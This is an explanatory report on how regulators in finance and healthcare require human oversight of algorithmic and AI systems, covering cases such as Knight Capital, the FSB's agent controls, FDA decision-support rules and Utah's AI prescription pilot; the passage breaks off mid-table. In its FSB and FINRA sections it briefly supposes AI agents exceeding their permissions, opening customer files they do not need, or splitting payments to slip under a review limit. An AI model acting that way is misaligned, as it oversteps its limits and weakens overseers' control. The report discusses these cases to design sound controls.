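Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

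The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21) made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses a predictive rather than a generative model to calculate the probability that someone will repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA outlined how the score worked but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

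The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

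The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A lender could record when its loan officers depart from the score, and why, although few departures might only mean that the score is good. The Court's reasoning could also apply to a language model's written recommendation to refuse a loan, but this is an inference, because the judgment concerned a probability score.

### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

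Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which is much harder to check than whether a stop button exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check compliance in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a way to stop the system. This takes little effort, but an overseer who meets all the requirements on the list could still miss every error the system makes.

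Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and test whether they spot faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another hospital. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed right answer. For example, experts may disagree about whether an overseer was right to reject a credit decision, because definitions of fairness conflict.

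Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This could miss a system that passes the checklist but has inattentive reviewers. It might be better to decide when to run experiments based on the severity of the possible harm, and to require them for emergency triage whatever the checklist shows.

Even a good experiment needs a pass mark, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum for false alarms. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in a simulated shift and the nurse catches 40. The measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The hospital would also have to count how many correct rankings the nurse changed, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete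 standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

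## What do financial regulators require, from trading algorithms to AI agents?

The EU's AI Act sets no time limit for an overseer to respond. EU rules on algorithmic trading are more exact and require firms to have systems that alert staff within five seconds. Most trading algorithms are not generative, but regulators have been overseeing them in real time for longer than any other software in finance.

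### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The software did not use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. A 2005 change that Knight never retested had stopped Power Peg from registering when a customer's order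 was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff could have found the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody noticed the fault in time.

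Knight's monitoring screen relied on people to watch it and raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display the limits that traders were supposed to observe, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system sending the orders.

When staff realised something was wrong, they tried to diagnose it while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the system before investigating. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, although it didn't build up evenly and Knight still had to sell off the positions.

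### Automatic limits first, people second

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, or that have an erroneous price or size. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

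Firms need to limit both the size of single orders and their total exposure. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. A limit on total exposure could have stopped them early, if the order system had enforced it.

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018 and gives more detail on the division of work between software and staff.

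| Control | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Set the range |
| Size limits | Keeps unusually large orders out of the market | Set the maximum value and volume |
| Repetition limit | Disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times | Decide whether to switch it back on |
| Live monitoring | Raises an alert within five seconds of the relevant event | Investigate and intervene |
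| Kill switch | Cancels any or all orders that have not yet been filled | Decide when to use it |

Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it live. At all times, compliance staff must be able to use the kill switch or reach someone who can. If a firm's limits block an order, the firm may send it only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

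At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds before an alert was due, and far more while someone read it. The alert is therefore a second line of defence behind the automatic limits, and people decide whether to make an exception, stop the system or restart it. A kill switch that only cancelled unfilled orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because the faulty server would have kept sending new ones.

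Limits work less well when a person can dismiss them easily. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK regulators that fined the bank in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to a trading algorithm. The trader had approved the order by clicking past a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could override the warnings that weren't firm blocks without scrolling through the rest. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

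These controls suit trading because an order, like a payment, consists of a few fields that software can check against numerical limits. But when a language model writes a letter explaining a pension transfer, the dangerous error may be one plausible sentence, which software can't check that way. For that kind of output, a bank needs another way to decide what the model may do.

### How US banks check models

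US bank regulators have traditionally focused on the model itself. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. They defined a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. They noted that a model could cause losses because it was wrong or because someone used it for a purpose it didn't suit.

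SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to validate them before and during use. To validate a model, reviewers examined whether its design made sense, monitored whether it still worked as intended, and compared its estimates with what later happened. The guidance's underlying principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people informed and independent enough to find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. This depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence within the bank. The Financial Stability Board now sets similar conditions for people who oversee AI.

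This kind of review can prevent harm that nobody would catch in real time. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for trading, expecting it to outperform the existing model. Tests showed that it didn't do so consistently, and that its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Someone watching individual trades could easily have put the same weakness down to bad luck. (The model was predictive, not generative.)

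Large language models are hard to fit into this framework, because a customer's complaint, for example, may have no single correct summary to compare the output with. It is also unclear whether a model that writes text produces a "quantitative estimate", although a bank could prompt it for one.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance still covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies to a statistical model that a bank uses to score a credit application, but not to a language model that reads the same application and recommends refusing it, even though the language model's errors may be harder to find.

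The exclusion doesn't exempt the language model from the law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender must still be able to give an applicant the specific reasons for a refusal. But banks lost their most familiar supervisory guidance on who should challenge a model, and how, just as many were starting to use generative models. They can still apply the old methods voluntarily, but agents need additional safeguards because validating a model in advance doesn't stop a wrong payment once the agent is running.

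US supervisors may not want to fill the whole gap. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. She also chairs the Financial Stability Board committee to which GFMA (2026), a global association of financial firms, addressed its comments on that board's June draft.

### The Board's draft controls for agents

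That draft has the most detailed list of controls for AI agents in finance. Suppose a bank's agent pays suppliers on behalf of small businesses. The Board's suggestions for such an agent include:

- giving it an individual identifier, so that staff can tell which agent did what;
- giving it "least privilege", which means only the permissions it needs for its task;
- listing actions that it must never take, and others that need a person's approval because they are high-risk or outside its original scope;
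- requiring approval by one person, or by two, for transactions above a set value;
- restricting its direct access to payment systems, so that it prepares a payment and a person executes it;
- recording its transactions, the main steps that led to them, and the data and tools it used.

Of the last two controls, only restricting the agent's access can directly block a bad payment. If the agent cannot reach the payment system, a bad instruction stays a draft until a person acts on it. A record of the agent's steps can still give an early warning. For example, it can show the agent opening customer files it doesn't need for an invoice, a sign that it may be exceeding its task, before it has moved any money.

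Limits on single payments can miss a large total made up of small payments, as Knight's small trades showed. If the limit is £5,000, an agent could pay a £20,000 invoice in five instalments of £4,000 without triggering a review. The agent might do this because the supplier offered instalments, without intending to evade the limit. A bank could address this by also limiting the total that an agent pays to one recipient, or from one account, in a day. The SEC's rule for trading already limits total exposure as well as single orders.

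Requiring two people to approve large payments also protects less when both rely on the same summary written by the agent. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. But if the summary is misleading, they will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. At least one of them should check the payment against the original invoice.

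Under the draft, firms should also check the reviewers. Staff who approve all of an agent's recommendations unchanged may not be scrutinizing them, while frequent overrides may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Firms should investigate both patterns and reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate agent would also approve nearly everything. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a run of 200 payments has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, so approving them all is little evidence of carelessness. For 1,000 payments that chance falls below 1%, so a reviewer who approved them all has almost certainly missed an error. To do this calculation, the bank needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate, for example from a second team that rechecks a random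 sample.

Firms can also change the form of oversight while a system is running, and the draft suggests setting triggers for this based on performance or users' requests. An agent that normally works under human-on-the-loop oversight might need approval for every payment once its error rate passes a threshold. The Board generally prefers firms to set such thresholds before they see the results, which makes it harder to excuse poor results afterwards. Its idea of a kill switch ranges from a full shutdown to handing part of the work back to people. Either option requires enough trained staff to take over, as it would in an emergency department whose triage model had stopped.

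Measuring an agent's performance is difficult. The Board notes that a firm has to judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. An agent that paid the right supplier after reading another customer's bank statements would pass a test of the payment alone. The draft also warns that a system capable of doing a task may not do it reliably.

The Board accepts that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by other AI systems, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

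### What changed in October

The Board strengthened its advice on agents in the final version of 15 October. According to The Express Tribune, it cited feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. It called for risk-based approval triggers and more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses.

The draft had already suggested approval "at appropriate checkpoints". A trigger is more useful to an overseer because the firm has to define it in advance. Software can enforce a rule such as "ask before any payment to a new recipient", and an auditor can test it. If the rule is only "ask when appropriate", the agent decides when it needs supervision. The Board still lets each firm choose its triggers, so a firm could choose ones that are rarely met.

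The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their human resources processes as agents spread through the firm, and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, the Board instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they are given in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees had some merit, since new staff also get a named account, limited access and closer supervision at first. But it could encourage managers to trust an agent as they would a person. A payments clerk who has handled 500 invoices sensibly will probably query an instruction to pay all of next year's invoices today. An agent with the same record might carry it out, because paying early meets the goal of never paying late. If the bank runs 50 copies of that agent, they could all make the mistake in the same hour.

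The final report keeps some of the controls that firms use for staff. It says that agents should have unique identifiers so that systems can distinguish them from human users, according to 葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, a Chinese-language news report. It also introduces the term "least agency", which 葉 describes as giving an agent only the permissions and access its task requires. This sounds much like the draft's "least privilege", but the new name suggests limiting what an agent may decide as well as what it may open. The final report also warns that staff who rely too heavily on AI may lose professional skills, which would leave them less able to take over when an agent fails.

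One of the Board's case studies shows why a person can't approve everything. 葉 reports that a large multinational bank uses agents to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day, or over 900 a second, and that the agents are responsible for 75% of its rules for preventing card fraud. People can set the agents' limits and review new rules, but they can't examine each signal. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. This is encouraging, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the fall the agents caused, and the figure doesn't measure how many honest customers had their cards blocked.

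None of the 12 practices is binding, and a bank that follows them must still comply with national rules. DIGIT reports that the Board describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. The June draft called them a "menu".

The Financial Stability Board's draft practices may still affect what supervisors ask. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence supervision because it brought together what major regulators already wanted. The Board's members include authorities from 25 jurisdictions, and an examiner in any of them could use the list of practices to question a bank about its AI agents.

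### National regulators and the duty to review

Hong Kong has some of the most specific rules for firms that use generative models. In a November 2024 circular, its Securities and Futures Commission classified using language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For these uses, a licensed firm should have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The firm should also test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer. A chatbot that gave clients instant investment advice without human review would be hard to reconcile with the circular.

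In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, set a more temporary requirement. It told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, to ensure outputs were accurate and not misleading. Banks should also let customers opt out or ask for human intervention where practicable. The authority set no date or error rate at which the early stage ends, so each bank decides when it has enough evidence to relax its checks.

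In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, applies its existing rules to AI. Under one of them, a qualified supervisor must generally approve a written communication before a broker sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, whether a person or a language model drafted it. A chatbot's reply to one customer usually counts as correspondence, which brokers must supervise but don't have to approve in advance. The rule therefore uses the number of recipients as a measure of harm, which makes sense for a misleading advertisement but works poorly when one customer asks whether to sell all their investments.

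In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority that a user intended to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict what they can do. Firms don't have to follow these suggestions, but brokers have a binding duty to supervise their business, and FINRA can discipline a broker that supervises an AI agent inadequately.

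The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also relies on existing rules. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples are meant to help firms apply the current framework to AI.

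Two parts of that framework matter most for oversight. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and must monitor the outcomes those customers get. Under the senior managers regime, the regulator can act against an individual manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who approved an agent without finding out whether anyone could stop it might struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. Managers therefore have a personal reason to check, but neither rule specifies how much time a reviewer needs or which payments should be held for review.

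Singapore's financial regulator has not yet decided what more to require for AI agents, but the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in all sectors in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before irreversible actions like making a payment or permanently deleting data. Under this approach, an instant transfer of £4,000 could require approval even though it falls below a £5,000 limit.

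## What do healthcare regulators require?

Financial regulators mostly tell firms how to supervise their own software, whereas the US rules for medical software depend first on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. If a clinician can, the maker can sell the product without going through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Otherwise the software is a device, and the maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective.

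### Four criteria for software that advises clinicians

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA interprets the law in non-binding guidance called *Clinical Decision Support Software*. A product is outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
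2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

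The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A language model can meet them if it reads a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the scan itself. It can also use a single blood glucose result, which is medical information, but not a stream of readings from a glucose monitor, which is a pattern. The second criterion also requires the information to come from sources accepted in medicine, so a model that bases a diagnosis on material nobody can verify doesn't meet it.

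The third criterion rules out software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement, and all software that advises patients. The same language model could therefore count as a device when it suggests tests to a patient but not when it suggests them to a doctor.

As in the IMDRF scheme, all of this depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it doesn't turn the product into a medical device.

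### Why urgent advice fails the fourth criterion

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what patient data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The software still counts as a medical device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the development data, or which variables influenced the suggestions.

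Good documentation is no use to someone who can't stop to read it. The FDA therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. The guidance pairs similar products to show where the line falls:

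| Subject | FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules | Device under FDA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
| Risk of death | Estimates it for 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Estimates it during surgery or a hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

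In deciding whether software is a device, the FDA considers whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation, but it doesn't specify a number of minutes. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry, an official said that software isn't always a device just because it predicts harm within 24 hours or is used in acute care. A developer of software for a busy ward may find it hard to judge in advance whether clinicians will have enough time, since a doctor with twelve patients has less time for each than a doctor with one.

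A product that fails the criterion can still reach the market. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device, so the FDA can ask for evidence that it works before a hospital relies on it. Trading rules that put automatic limits ahead of human intervention follow a similar logic.

Some lawyers dispute the urgency rule. When the FDA published an earlier version in 2022, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson objected that Congress had not put time-critical decisions into the definition of a device, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. Thompson's legal objection seems weaker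 than Cooley's objection to the evidence. Congress did require that clinicians be able to review the basis of the advice, which takes time, but one old paper is thin support for a claim about how doctors behave with modern software.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

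The main change is that the FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules on software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion. For example, a program could now name a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider. But a language model that missed a second suitable antibiotic would also name just one, and the doctor would have no list to compare it with.

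FDA officials also said at the town hall that the urgency rule, which used to fall under the third criterion, now counts only under the fourth. This matters because the new leniency covers only products that fail the third criterion, so software that gives a single urgent recommendation is still a device.

The FDA's revised guidance left the four criteria unchanged because they are in the statute, and software that advises patients still counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

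An FDA official said that a product using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The FDA has no specific advice on what kind of usability test would show this. A doctor has much more to check when the model shows the guideline passage and laboratory result behind its suggestion than when it gives only a fluent explanation, which may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

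### Generative devices and the FDA

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that none of them used generative AI. Several companies have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a promising device closer contact with the FDA and faster review but doesn't authorise its sale. Some of these companies develop software that drafts radiology reports. Harrison.ai also received the designation in late November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

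A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Most other generative tools are designed to avoid functions that would make them devices, and a lawyer told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Hospitals that use these tools therefore can't rely on the FDA to have tested them.

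The FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative mental health devices on 6 November 2025. They saw promise in the devices but stressed people's susceptibility to AI output, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the possible effects of long-term use (ICT&health, *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices*, 2025). Suicidal thoughts are particularly hard to oversee in real time because a patient may mention them to a chatbot at night, when no therapist is reading the conversation.

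The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools. That left out the chatbots many people already use for support. MedTech Dive reports that one speaker cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on a broader approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. The paper is not draft guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. The approach would rank each function by the harm an incorrect output could do and by how independently the function acts. The scale for independence runs from information that doesn't direct any action, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous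 action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Functions for patients might need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise an error.

A generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with exams, supervision and public reporting. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That seems reasonable where doctors can correct errors, but if an error could kill, monitoring may detect the problem only after patients have died.

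The paper drew more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that some came from groups representing hospitals and doctors, which want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. For software outside device law, the fourth criterion instead makes the clinician's own review the main safeguard.

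### Decisions that only a person may make

Some rules require a person to make certain decisions, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

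The last requirement matters because a doctor's signature is little proof that the doctor considered the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a non-generative algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process didn't deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, but 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a patient's history.

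Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a similar rule in WISeR, which started in six states in 2026 and is due to run until 2031. Private companies use AI to review requests for selected services that may be wasteful. A licensed clinician must sign off before a company formally denies a request, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. WISeR excludes emergency services and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if substantially delayed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025).

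The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. If that share were 10%, a hypothetical figure, denying a $5,000 procedure could earn the company $500, while approving it would earn nothing. The clinician's review is supposed to stop wrongful denials, but the company has a financial reason to prefer a reviewer who upholds them. Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) notes that several states prohibit such payment arrangements for commercial insurers' coverage decisions.

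Both rules require a human to review refusals but not approvals. This protects patients from losing care they need and saves reviewers' time. It gives less protection to patients whose insurers approve needless operations, which may be harder to reverse than refusals.

Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

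### Utah's prescription pilot

By contrast, around the start of 2026 Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A state office agreed to relax some of Utah's rules for the trial.

In the renewal process that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes, a patient first confirms their identity and that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

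The system may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment. The pilot also excludes injectables and drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

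Oversight of the AI's prescription renewals loosens in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every AI decision afterwards, Healthesystems reports. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor, so a person can still stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug. But the pharmacist may not know about a recent blood test showing that the drug is unsafe for the patient.

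Review after release can still count as real-time oversight if the harm builds slowly. A doctor who spots an unsuitable blood pressure drug after a week may still prevent kidney damage, but a dangerous drug interaction could harm the patient on the first day.

Accounts differ on the size of the first stage: 250 patients overall or, according to Becker's Hospital Review, 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because even 250 cases without a serious error would be consistent with a true serious-error rate of about 1.2%. If doctors checked only 250 patients across all 192 drugs, many drugs would have had one or two checks, or none.

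In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases, and under the second stage's rules those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy before a doctor saw them. A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong or the renewal was dangerous, since a doctor might have wanted a blood test first.

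The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. If 250 patients had each made one request, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and 91% agreement on those would be consistent with a true agreement rate of roughly 86% to 94%. The state has started an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and some of the clinicians in charge of licensing said the programme had blindsided them (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation in the first stage (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). That answers the worry only for the first stage. In May the office also examined whether to require access to the patient's health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy,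 *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A pharmacy database can confirm that a patient has been taking a drug, but a health record may also contain test results and a doctor's reasons for stopping the drug.

Utah can relax only its own rules. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper gives prescribing as an example of fully autonomous action. Under the discussion paper's approach, prescribing would presumably get closer scrutiny than advice to a doctor.

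### Clinical notes and international guidance

NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 on a much more common use of generative AI, ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Clinicians must review the output before acting on it, and each organisation needs a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment. Software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is.

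The distinction makes sense because a summary can leave out a symptom without any sign that it is missing. The FDA lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can stay outside US device law if they meet all four criteria. The same summarising tool could therefore be a device in England but not in the United States. However, device status in England may add little independent scrutiny, because makers of the lowest-risk devices generally certify their own products.

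Reviewing a note is also easiest straight after the consultation, while the clinician remembers what the patient said. A doctor who signs 20 notes at the end of the day is less likely to notice a symptom the AI invented, even with more time to read.

The World Health Organization published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its more than 40 recommendations are mainly for governments and developers, and do not bind member states. The guidance says governments should assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and require independent audits after large-scale release. It says developers should design models for well-defined tasks. It also warns that automation bias could lead clinicians to overlook errors they would otherwise catch. The audits would address a gap in rules that rely on clinicians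 to catch errors, because an auditor can find a pattern of errors that no single doctor would see.

### Review, limits on scope, or a ban

Clinician review is the most flexible of these approaches. A doctor can notice that a patient differs from the cases the developers expected, which a rule written in advance can't do. But the protection depends on the doctor paying attention in every case.

Limits on scope don't depend on anyone's attention. If Doctronic's software blocks opioid renewals, it will block them even when the doctors are tired. But Utah's limits rely on a list of drugs, and the danger often comes from giving a particular drug to a particular patient. A common blood pressure tablet can harm someone whose kidneys have started to fail, so the pilot still needs a reliable way to identify such patients and send them to a doctor.

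A ban is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and nobody can intervene in time. Therapy by chatbot can meet both conditions, since a conversation may become harmful within minutes. But a ban also takes an option away from people who can't find or afford a therapist. Some of them may turn to a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. The Illinois ban may not cover such a chatbot, and it may have fewer safeguards than a product built for patients.

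Regulators have too little evidence to know which error is worse. The FDA is letting patients use Limbic's voice agent so that data can be collected, but that use would be hard to reconcile with the Illinois law unless a licensed therapist conducted the therapy. If the data show that the agent helps patients and reliably passes emergencies to a person, the case for a complete ban will weaken.

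## What must happen, step by step, for a person to oversee a generative model in real time?

Most rules in finance and healthcare leave the bank or hospital to decide when a person should step in. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot to move an appointment. Software can check the request when it arrives and the reply while the model is writing it. The hospital can hold the finished reply before the patient sees it, and can require approval before the model changes the booking. Staff can reverse the change for a while afterwards, and later audit what happened. The times below are rough estimates.

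| Point | What software can check | What a person can do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
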